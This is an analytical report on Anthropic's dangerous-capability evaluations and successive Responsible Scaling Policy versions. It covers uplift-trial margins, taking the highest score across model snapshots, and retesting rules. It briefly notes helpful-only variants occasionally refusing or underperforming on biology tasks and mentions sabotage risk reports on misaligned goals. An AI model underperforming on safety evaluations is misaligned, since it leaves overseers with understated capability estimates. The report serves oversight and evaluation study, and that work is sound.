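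Later training could have given Opus 4 the 7 more points it needed to reach the limit. That would not have changed the protections, because Anthropic was already releasing the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. It would only have made it more definite that the model needed them. Opus 4 would have required ASL-4 only if it had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, which Anthropic assessed with other tests and considered still far away.

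### Sampling error and a revised rubric

These distances are less exact than they look. Anthropic reported a spread of ±13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups, and ±11 points for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, each group's average has a standard error of about 4 points.

The limit is 2.8 times the control score, so an error in the control average also matters more than an error in the assisted average. An error of 4.3 points in the control average moves the limit by about 12 points. When the error in the assisted group is included, the standard error of the distance to the limit is about 13 points for either model. Opus 4's distance was 7 points, about half the standard error, so the trial could not show which side of the limit the model was on. Sonnet 4's distance was 28 points, a little more than twice the standard error, so its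 snapshot was fairly likely to be below the limit.

If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% for Opus 4 would have reached the limit of 2.8 times uplift. For Sonnet 4 to reach it in this way, the control average would have had to fall to 15%.

Grading adds another uncertainty, which can be as large as the effect of changing snapshots. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure for the same model was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. On a 25% baseline, the two figures are about 14 points apart, which is twice Opus 4's distance to the limit and half of Sonnet 4's distance. Comparing Sonnet 4's 1.70 with the original 2.1 would also wrongly suggest that the new model was less helpful than the old one.

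Anthropic kept the limit at 2.8 times when the rubric changed. It isn't known how the Claude 4 plans would have scored under the old rubric, but if their uplift had been higher in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have reached about 3.5 times, well over the limit, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3 times, still under it. So the rubric change probably doesn't affect the verdict on Sonnet 4 either.

### The follow-up on Sonnet 4

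Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it planned to extend the Sonnet 4 work "with further analysis and testing" but did not expect the results to change its determination. The system card's changelog, which runs to September 2, 2025, lists a new footnote, formatting fixes and corrected figures for a coding test, but no new trial results. When Anthropic reported an expert trial with Opus 4.5 that November, it compared the model with Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not with Sonnet 4.

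If Anthropic ran the additional tests, it did not add the results to the card. The estimate that the released Sonnet 4 was only slightly more helpful than the snapshot is still reasonable, but one more group of eight to ten people, using a later snapshot and graded on the same rubric, could have tested it directly.

### Thinner margins in later trials

The expert trial for Opus 4.5 concerned the higher CBRN-4 threshold. PhD-level participants wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal.

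Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, an uplift of 1.97 times. These figures imply a control average of about 0.34 and a first limit of about 0.68, so the participants' average was roughly one percentage point below the limit. They had used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic believed had "performed equivalently" to the released model on automated tests. Comparing automated scores could not establish that the two would perform within one point of each other in a human trial. A very small improvement in later training would have been enough to push the average past the first limit.

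However, crossing the limit would not have settled the verdict. The protocols still contained 5.8 critical failures on average, and Anthropic said that even one would probably make a protocol unworkable. Anthropic also called both limits highly conservative. Each group had about ten people, so chance could easily have moved the result by more than the one-point shortfall.

Changes to the trial had larger effects than the missing point. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the implied control average rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. Three months later, Anthropic reported the average score for Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining why. If the control average stayed the same, the uplift would fall to about 1.8 times.

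For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reported the result in critical failures alone and, after consulting experts, lowered the warning threshold from 4.5 to 1.8. It argued that the stricter requirement better reflected the obstacles people face in carrying out a complex protocol. The change affects how the next two results look.

| Model used | People in the assisted group | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Limit in use |
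|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

Mythos Preview would have crossed the old limit but was far from the new one. The new limit is easier to defend, since a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. By then Anthropic also used the trial for a different purpose, classifying it as a test of help with known weapons, and the company already had safeguards on Mythos Preview against that kind of misuse. Even so, the choice of limit affected this result more than any plausible difference between two late snapshots would have.

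Such a difference would be hard to detect with a trial of this size, as the Opus 4.6 results show. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, yet participants using it scored lower and made more critical errors than those using Opus 4.5. Different time limits may explain part of this, although Anthropic later reported that all participants had 16 working hours, spread over three or four days. If a trial with ten people per group can't reliably show which of two successive models is more helpful, repeating it on the final snapshot would reveal only a large change unless the groups were also larger.

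The Mythos 5 trials also used an earlier snapshot, but there is no comparable margin to calculate because Anthropic reported the biology trial mainly through ratings and descriptions. The teams considered the uplift moderate to high at most steps, and none of the five plans was free of critical gaps. How much the earlier snapshot matters therefore depends on whether later training could have repaired the particular weaknesses that graders and red-teamers found, such as over-optimistic first plans and poor recovery from errors. Anthropic expected that better prompting and software tools could reduce two of these weaknesses without any change to the weights: invented citations and data, and a tendency to lose track of requirements in long sessions.

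## Does taking the highest score from any snapshot prevent a missed capability?

Taking the highest score only partly prevents a missed capability. If one tested version of a model shows a dangerous ability, that result counts in the release decision, even when the released model scores lower. The rule can't catch an ability that emerged after the last run of a test, or one that every tested version failed to show. It also makes models harder to compare, because a model tested in more versions has more chances to score high by luck.

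### The rule as a formula

No snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in every domain, so Anthropic gave the people deciding on its release the highest scores that any snapshot had reached. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic "compiled all scores achieved by any model snapshot" into its report for decision-makers, and it used the same words for its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later wording is slightly broader, since a full set of scores includes the highest one and also lets decision-makers see whether it is an outlier.

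Let t be a test, S(t) the set of versions that took it, and x(t, s) the score of version s. The score that counts is then:

M(t) = the maximum of x(t, s) over all versions s in S(t)

An M(t) below the threshold helps rule out the danger. If the released model took the test, M(t) is at least as high as that model's score, which is why Anthropic calls the approach conservative.

Suppose the threshold on a virology test is 55, an early snapshot scores 60, and the released model scores 45. The released model would pass as safe on its own score, but the highest score from any snapshot, M(t), is 60, so the test can't rule out the capability. This caution is reasonable when an ability seems to disappear late in training. The later training may only have made the model less likely to use the ability, in which case someone who stole the weights might recover it with a little fine-tuning. The drop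 may also be due to chance.

Taking the highest score on each test can describe a model that never existed, with the virology skill of one snapshot and the programming skill of another. This matters little when each domain has its own threshold. Within a domain, it can overstate the danger, because an attacker needs one model that can do all the steps. Anthropic also combined versions within a single test. Sonnet 4's score of 0.635 on the second long virology task was a ceiling across several snapshots, and a helpful-only version did the part that the main model had refused.

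Taking the highest score helps only when scores fall at some point during training. If they rise steadily, the maximum is simply the latest score. Suppose three snapshots score 40, 45 and 48 on the same virology test, and the released model would have scored 56 but never took it. M(t) is 48, so Anthropic would miss that the released model had crossed the threshold.

When only one version takes a test, the highest score is that version's score. This is true of most of the uplift trials and some of the evidence on AI research. Seven Anthropic researchers tried early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 in the weeks before its release, and none thought it could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher. Anthropic relied on this survey and one set of automated research tasks to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold. It had no survey result from the final version that could have raised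 the estimate.

Taking the highest score also doesn't correct for a testing fault that affects every snapshot. If a poor prompt or a broken tool lowers all the scores, the highest is still too low.

### How chance raises the highest score

Suppose that six snapshots are equally capable and would all score 50 on a perfectly accurate test. The real test has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the highest of the six scores will average about 56.3. The excess grows with the number of results, from about 2.8 points with two to 8.1 with twelve, the most that one test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce.

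Taking the highest score makes a rule-out safer but causes more false alarms. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, a single measurement will fall below it half the time, but all six will fall below it only once in 64 times. If the true score is 5 points below the threshold, a single measurement will cross it about 16% of the time, while at least one of six will cross it about 65% of the time. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because snapshots that answer the same questions share some of their random error.

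Taking the highest score is a bigger problem when comparing models. If Anthropic tests six snapshots of an old model and only one of an equally capable new model, the new model will look about 6 points weaker. Such an error could hide a real increase in capability, which is dangerous when Anthropic argues that a new model needs no further protection because it is no more capable than an old one.

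Anthropic has rejected using a maximum when luck would affect it too much. On a set of questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48, but scored 0.79 when graders counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. On the long virology tasks, however, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. Such a score can be a maximum taken twice, first over attempts and then over model versions.

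A model's results can change a lot between system cards when they depend on the best run. The table compares the figures Anthropic published for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 by August 2025 with those it gave for the same models in September, when it released Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | Opus 4, by August | Opus 4, September | Opus 4.1, August | Opus 4.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code, hard variant (best run) | 72.65× | 48.92× | 58.47× | 66.86× |
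| Training a simulated four-legged robot (best run, threshold 1) | 1.25 | 0.769 | 1.183 | 1.005 |
| Speeding up language-model training (average best speedup) | 2.993× | 2.8× | 2.837× | 2.5× |

Opus 4 scored higher than Opus 4.1 on the first two tests in August but lower in September. Its score on the robot test also fell from above the threshold to below it. New runs or changes to the test setup could explain this without any change to the weights. The scores in the third row, which are averaged over runs, changed less. In August, only one of Opus 4.1's 30 attempts at the robot test had crossed the threshold, so its best run was weak evidence of a reliable skill.

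### How much the choice of version matters

Helpful-only variants don't always score highest. The final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored higher than their helpful-only variants on the first long virology task, so Anthropic would have underestimated both models if it had tested only the variants.

Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on two evaluations. A helpful-only variant beat the release snapshot at designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies and on a group of computational biology tasks. Anthropic published the variant's results for both but didn't say how large the difference was or what caused it. Refusals by the release snapshot are the obvious explanation, but the two versions' training also differed.

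For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran the biological and AI research tests on either the final snapshot or a helpful-only version trained from it. This is better than testing an old helpful-only snapshot, because the newer version includes whatever the model had learned by the end of training. Anthropic can therefore produce such a version, at least for automated tests.

The comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 is the clearest example of one that went wrong because the versions differed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that Opus 4.1 scored 0.67 on the second long virology task, against 0.72 for Opus 4, and described this as "slightly poorer performance". The entire loss was in designing genetic sequences, where the score fell from 0.91 to 0.85, while both models scored 0.79 on laboratory protocols. A reader would naturally have concluded that the update had made Claude a little worse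 at this work.

A month later, in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic instead attributed Opus 4.1's lower score to not having used a helpful-only model for that evaluation. Opus 4's 0.72 was the highest score from several snapshots, so Anthropic had compared the old model's best result with a more restricted test of the new one. Opus 4.1 may have been as capable as Opus 4 on this task, or more capable.

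The mistake had little practical effect because Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 protections and both scores were in the test's inconclusive middle range. But for a model close to a threshold, a five-point difference could change the verdict, and in this case the explanation for the difference appeared only in a later card.

Including a helpful-only variant doesn't ensure that the highest score reflects the model's full capability, because these variants can also refuse or underperform. In testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the helpful-only model occasionally did so on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work has both peaceful and dangerous applications). Anthropic didn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

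### The narrow margin on Sonnet 4.5's coding test

The difference between versions matters most when a score is close to its threshold. For example, Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 20.4 of the 45 harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, 2.1 short of the threshold of 22.5.

Anthropic previously used 42 problems and later added three, which complicates comparison with earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 would also have been below the old limit of 21. It solved 17.4 of the original 42 (41%) if it always solved the three added problems, and 20.4 (49%) if it never solved them.

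Random variation between runs probably isn't why Sonnet 4.5 scored below the threshold. The threshold applies to an average over ten runs. With 45 problems and this success rate, the standard error of that average is at most about 1.1 problems, so the shortfall was about two standard errors. Further training could more plausibly have closed the gap. Opus 4 solved 39.5% of the original problems and Opus 4.1 solved 43.8%, a gain of 4.3 percentage points from an update that Anthropic called incremental. Sonnet 4.5 was 4.7 points below the threshold, so a gain of the same size would have left it just short.

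Anthropic tested a version from the end of training, so the size of the margin mattered less. If it had last run this test before a final stretch of training on programming, taking the highest score from earlier snapshots would not have made the margin safe. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have changed the protections, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place and wrote that its models were already "arguably" at the level of ability this test was meant to detect. But Anthropic would have lost its simplest argument for ruling out AI R&D-4 and would have depended more on the survey and its second set of research tasks, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 against a limit of 0.6.

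Anthropic did not treat every score above a limit as decisive. Sonnet 4.5 sped up language-model training by an average of 5.5 times, above the limit of 4, and it crossed the limit for the hard variant of the low-level code test for the first time. Anthropic concluded that a few of these tests could no longer rule anything out and gave more weight to the remaining evidence. Choosing the score cautiously is therefore only part of reaching a cautious verdict, because Anthropic must also decide what to do when the highest score is above the limit.

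### Can readers tell which score they are seeing?

Readers usually can't tell both the highest score from any snapshot and the released model's score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, Anthropic generally kept the highest scores in its internal reports. One exception was the note identifying the Claude 4 scores on the second virology task as a ceiling.

The Sonnet 4.5 card mixes two reporting rules. Anthropic stated in the introduction that results came from the deployed model unless otherwise specified. In the biology section, it stated that "taken broadly" the reported scores were the highest from helpful-only and safety-trained variants. Two sets of results have notes attributing them to the helpful-only variant. If a biology score has no note, a reader might assume that the released model scored highest, but can't be sure.

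A reader would need the released model's score, the highest score and the number of versions tested to tell whether the highest score is a cautious estimate or a lucky result. A high score from one version out of six may be noise, but it is much more likely to reflect a real ability if several other versions score almost as high.

### What happened to the rule in 2026

Anthropic kept the rule for automated biology tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview but has not stated it consistently since. Anthropic did not mention a highest score when it described its biology tests of Opus 4.8.

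This could have distorted the comparison Anthropic used to clear Opus 4.8. If the Opus 4.8 scores came only from the final snapshot, Mythos Preview had more chances to score well. It led by only 4 and 5 points on the two long virology tasks, and in the noise example, testing extra versions could produce gaps that large. Its lead of about 10 points on virology questions with images is harder to explain this way, so Anthropic was still probably right that Opus 4.8 was weaker.

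Anthropic explicitly used the rule again for Opus 5 in July 2026. It tested several snapshots and a helpful-only version for chemical and biological risks, and published the highest score on each evaluation as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling". On the first long virology task, that score was 0.802, against a benchmark of 0.80 for notable capability. A margin of 0.002 has no meaning by itself when the score is the highest from several versions, but Anthropic was already applying protections against help with known weapons.

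For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic described which snapshots it used but did not say that it took the highest score on each test. It ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final version. Testing the final version avoids missing an ability that appeared late, but can't reveal one that an earlier snapshot had and the final version lost.

The same card shows that a small lead can mean little. On the virology questions with images, Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 under the old software, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 after Anthropic updated it. Anthropic did not consider the deviations meaningful.

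### When other evidence outweighs the highest score

The assessment of Opus 5 also shows that evidence from one early snapshot can lead to a lower verdict than the highest scores suggest. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model, partly because of a small protein-design experiment on the early snapshot.

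Each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and carry out a design campaign by itself. It had to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on distinguishing the two proteins. The other produced nothing and was silent for its last eight hours. Both runs got stuck in repeated checking.

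This test was useful because short automated tasks may not show whether a model can complete a long project. But it compared only one run of Mythos 5 with two runs of a non-final Opus 5 snapshot. Later training might have reduced the excessive checking, and taking the highest score from that snapshot alone could not have shown the improvement.

Anthropic had some other support for its conclusion. It described excessive checking as a general limitation of Opus 5. Opus 5 also did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure when both models received graded reports of earlier attempts at the RNA design task. And even if the two models had been equally able, Anthropic would still have judged Opus 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, because it had judged Mythos 5 to be below it.

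The ranking still mattered because Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as Opus 4.8, whereas it had placed wider restrictions on dual-use biology research for the Mythos 5 generation. Repeating the protein-design campaign on the final Opus 5 would have tested whether the lighter protections were justified, and it would have needed no human participants.

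## What did the Responsible Scaling Policy require when a model improved after testing?

From September 2023 to February 2026, the policy required a new round of testing only when a model had improved by a set amount or a set time had passed. Anthropic did not have to retest a model for smaller gains made between its last test and its release. Version 1.0 included a numerical safety margin to cover these gains. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, after admitting that it could not confidently predict how large the margin was. From then on it relied on its own judgment of how far a model was below a threshold.

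### Version 1.0 and the sixfold buffer

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for signs of the next safety level after every fourfold increase in Effective Compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Effective Compute expresses a model's ability as an amount of training compute. If a better training method makes a model as good as one trained with four times the compute, its Effective Compute rises fourfold, even though the compute used hasn't changed. The definition in version 1.0 included improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute through results such as the model's error in predicting text from a test set.

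Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger while the model was still a sixfold increase in Effective Compute below the dangerous level. Suppose the danger begins at 60 units, so the tests should trigger at 10. A model just under 10 units doesn't trigger them, and its next tests are due after a fourfold increase, at just under 40. Those tests trigger, and the model's Effective Compute can still grow by half before it reaches 60. This margin was meant to let training continue safely while the tests were running. Anthropic later estimated that the field's Effective Compute had grown about 35-fold a year. At that pace, the fourfold increase would take almost five months and the final margin about six weeks, though a single large training run could cover both much faster.

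Two other provisions dealt with unfinished models. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it was dangerous at any stage of training, or if further post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost could make it dangerous. A snapshot might also do badly on tests only because it had not yet been fine-tuned, so Anthropic promised to fine-tune such snapshots before testing them.

Version 1.0 also covered what to do if a released model proved more capable than its tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, and then investigate what had gone wrong. Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model.

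### What Anthropic admitted in October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. On the page where it records changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) still lists the four shortfalls it published on October 15, 2024:

- It had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks in version 1.0 without updating the policy, which the text could be read as requiring.
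- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests "were not explicitly designed to establish" the sixfold buffer.

The three days hardly mattered, and Anthropic used them to improve its elicitation. The buffer mattered much more because it made a fourfold interval safe. Without it, a model that scored just below a test's limit might need only a small improvement to become dangerous. Weak elicitation increases this risk, because models then score below their real ability.

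Anthropic said it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while abilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the news post about the change, mentions the other three shortfalls but not the buffer.

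### Why three months became six

Version 2.0 took effect the same day and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also removed the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to say exactly how large a buffer should be.

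The six-month interval looks fairly safe if post-training improves at the average pace. Anthropic had estimated a threefold yearly gain, which is about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six, both well below fourfold. A fourfold gain in six months would require a sixteenfold yearly rate. A single intensive period of reinforcement learning could still exceed the average.

A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, thought it was fine for the time being to rely on a safe test result from the last six months. Once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, the commentator would want the final model tested before deployment. The commentator acknowledged that testing before deployment is costly, delays the release and gives companies a reason to rush.

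### Version 2.2 step by step

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 but left the testing rule essentially unchanged. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the process began with a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model. Its purpose was to find out whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

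1. It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of at least fourfold in Effective Compute.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured this by the calendar because it had no better way to estimate the effect of such improvements.

If neither applied, "no further testing is necessary". The Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment.

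A comprehensive assessment had to make the four-part case described earlier, with a margin for later enhancements. It also included informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold gain until ASL-3 protections were ready.

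A rule-out under version 2.2 was therefore supposed to hold until the next comprehensive assessment, even for somewhat better versions of the model. This is the best argument for testing a snapshot instead of the released model, because the forecasts, if sound, had already allowed for the remaining weeks of training.

Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. This target could give Anthropic a reason to test snapshots, because if a model made its fourfold gain during pretraining, the month could end before post-training was finished.

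| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that required new tests | Fourfold in Effective Compute | Fourfold in Effective Compute since the last comprehensive assessment |
| Time that required new tests | Three months | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation |
| Margin below the danger | Sixfold, as a design target | No fixed number; headroom and informal forecasts |
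| Deadline for finishing | None stated | Ideally about a month |
| If a released model needed protections it didn't have | Stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses | Apply interim measures that give equal assurance; if that is impossible, withdraw the model |

In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong called the new approach in the last row "slightly worse" than the old one. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to stop taking new customers for the model as soon as it found the problem. Under version 2.2, it could keep offering the model if it quickly put interim measures in place, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for a dangerous subject. But version 2.2 explicitly required Anthropic to withdraw the model if those measures were inadequate, which version 1.0 did not.

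### What the rule left open

Version 2.2 of the policy did not require Anthropic to test the exact weights it released. Testing only those weights would not have been enough, because Anthropic also had to test models without harmlessness training. But the policy could have required Anthropic to test a helpful-only variant made from the final snapshot, or limited the training that could follow a test, and it did neither.

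The policy also didn't specify whether the six months ran from the snapshot, the end of the assessment or the release of the assessed model. These dates can be many weeks apart. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO.

A larger gap was in how Anthropic measured improvement. In version 2.2, it defined a gain in Effective Compute as an improvement "from a pretrained model", and it planned to track the measure during pretraining, on datasets related to coding, science and other relevant subjects. But most of the change between a late snapshot and the released model comes after pretraining. One could read the criterion about automated tests as covering those later gains too. However, Anthropic added the six-month criterion because it couldn't measure them well, so in practice the policy accounted for them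 mainly by how much time had passed, and a month of minor adjustments counted the same as a month of intensive reinforcement learning.

### A hypothetical snapshot tested seven weeks before release

Suppose Anthropic completes a comprehensive assessment on April 1, including an uplift trial on a current snapshot, then continues reinforcement learning and releases the model on May 20. Pretraining is already over, so Effective Compute as tracked during pretraining has not changed. Only 49 days of the six months have passed. The model meets neither criterion, so the policy requires no further testing.

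At the average rate of post-training progress, the model would improve by about 16% in Effective Compute during those seven weeks, which an adequate margin should easily cover. But if the new training were unusually effective, it could produce a threefold gain, as much as an average year of progress. Anthropic would not have to run a new assessment even if it measured that gain perfectly, because the gain would be less than fourfold.

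Suppose the limit for acceptable uplift is 2.8 times, as in the Claude 4 trial. Uplift was 2.4 times with the April snapshot and would have been 2.9 times with the May version. The released model is over the limit, but the rule does not require Anthropic to repeat the trial, so Anthropic might not find out. Only two parts of the policy could prevent this mistake. Anthropic could have forecast the improvement in April and declined to rule out the danger, or the officer could order another assessment.

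Version 1.0 would not have required new tests in those seven weeks either, since three months had not passed and the gain was less than fourfold. It differed in its buffer, which, if it worked as intended, would have kept a snapshot just below the trigger a sixfold gain away from the danger. After a threefold gain, the released model would still have been a twofold gain away.

Version 2.2 also applied to existing models, so the released model could be due for a comprehensive assessment on October 1. If Anthropic then took a month to complete the assessment, customers would have had the model for more than five months by the time it was finished.

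### How Anthropic applied the rule to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, well within six months of the comprehensive assessment of Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the model met neither criterion relative to Opus 4 and that no new evaluations were required. It ran automated tests voluntarily but skipped the staff survey and the human trials. It also arranged no new testing by government partners, because it considered their assessments of Opus 4 still relevant.

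The results generally fit the description of an incremental update. For example, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 cybersecurity challenges, and Opus 4 solved 16. But Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of the gain in Effective Compute, so readers couldn't tell how far the model was from the fourfold threshold.

It is less clear whether Sonnet 4.5 met the threshold. Anthropic reported that the new model did better than Opus 4.1 on many evaluations, but judged that it was not "notably more capable", again without giving a figure. That judgment could be right, because a model can beat its predecessor on many tests with less than a fourfold gain in Effective Compute. Sonnet 4.5 appeared a little over four months after Opus 4. At the 35-fold yearly pace, Effective Compute would grow about 3.5-fold in that time, so a model that kept up with the field could have been just below the fourfold threshold.

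The interval could also have been almost six months, if Anthropic had tested Opus 4 seven weeks before releasing it and had counted from that test to the release of Sonnet 4.5. Version 1.0 would have required a new round of testing after three months, though some of it might have been automated.

Anthropic again ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, but it did extensive automated testing. Under the exemption, it ran fewer kinds of tests, but it worked from the final snapshot, so the versions it tested were closer to the released model than those in some of its comprehensive assessments.

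Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to both models as a precaution. This was an increase for the Sonnet line, since Sonnet 4 had been released under ASL-2. Anthropic did not need an uplift trial to justify the stronger protections, and a moderate error in estimating how much the model could help with known weapons would not have left it underprotected. But Anthropic still had to rule out the need for ASL-4, and it had no new human trials for Sonnet 4.5 to support that conclusion.

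### Opus 4.5, six months after Opus 4

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, six months after Opus 4. The six-month criterion alone would have required a comprehensive assessment by then, at least if the six months ran from the release of Opus 4 or earlier. Anthropic carried one out, with uplift trials, red-teaming by outside experts and third-party assessments. It gave the model's "strong performance across many evaluations" as the reason for the assessment and did not mention the six-month criterion.

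Two months earlier, Anthropic had used the same phrase about Sonnet 4.5, which it then exempted. The decisions may well have been consistent, since Opus 4.5 was the stronger model, but without a figure for either one, an outsider can't tell why they differed.

The assessment of Opus 4.5 also showed why the automated tests might be a poor trigger for fuller testing. Anthropic found that the model matched or slightly outperformed Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on a range of biology tasks. But in the expert uplift trial, it was "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier models, and participants made fewer critical errors. The trial was small and compared Opus 4.5 with older models, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a model could become much more useful to experts while its automated scores rose only slightly. If that happened within six months of the last assessment, the preliminary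 assessment might not trigger the human trial that would reveal it.

A comprehensive assessment did not guarantee that Anthropic tested the final version either. The uplift trials and red-teaming of Opus 4.5 used an older helpful-only snapshot.

### How far headroom and precaution made up for the gap

The rule had several strengths. A series of small updates could not keep resetting the baseline, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed. Opus 4.1 had no such assessment, so it did not restart the six-month clock. The longer interval also gave testers time for uplift trials. While a model was far below a threshold, a few weeks of further training were unlikely to change the conclusion.

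Headroom became less reliable as a model got closer to a threshold. In September 2025, Anthropic believed its models were "significantly far away" from CBRN-4, the threshold for helping a state weapons program. In November, Anthropic used almost the same words in one part of the Opus 4.5 card, but in another it called the CBRN-4 rule-out less clear than it would like. With a narrow margin, even an ordinary amount of late training could matter, but the rule still allowed the same fourfold gain and the same six months. Anthropic could tighten these limits at the officer's discretion but was not required to.

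Anthropic found a way to rely less on ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold, which made it less important whether a model had crossed it in the last weeks of training. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Such a report would meet the AI R&D-4 requirement for a written case about misaligned goals, and the other requirement, ASL-3 security, was already in place. Anthropic published the first report under this promise, for Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026.

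Anthropic could not do the same for CBRN-4, because it had not yet specified the ASL-4 protections it would have needed to apply as a precaution. It had to rely on its rule-out, supported partly by trials on earlier snapshots, until version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026.

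## How does the 2026 policy treat gains between one risk assessment and the next release?

Since February 2026, the policy has set no amount of improvement that automatically requires new tests. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks from its models, every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. The policy doesn't specify which weights Anthropic must test for either document. A gain late in training can therefore still go unmeasured, as it could under version 2.2, although the public should now get a fuller account of Anthropic's reasoning.

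### What version 3.0 replaced

In its post about the rewrite, Anthropic said that the capability thresholds in earlier versions of the policy had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models did well on most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

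Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Uplift trials on early snapshots have the same problem over a shorter period.

Anthropic also concluded that a single company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. The research organization GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause but had not lowered any protections. Anthropic kept some narrower promises to delay, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

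Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the comprehensive assessment with Risk Reports. For each model in a report, Anthropic must present its evidence about capabilities and behavior, describe the protections in place and assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, version 3.0 requires it to publish a discussion of how that model changes the latest report's analysis.

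Anthropic had already argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under Version 3.0, the conclusions of the last Risk Report similarly stand until Anthropic decides that a new model is different enough to reopen them.

### Four revisions in five months

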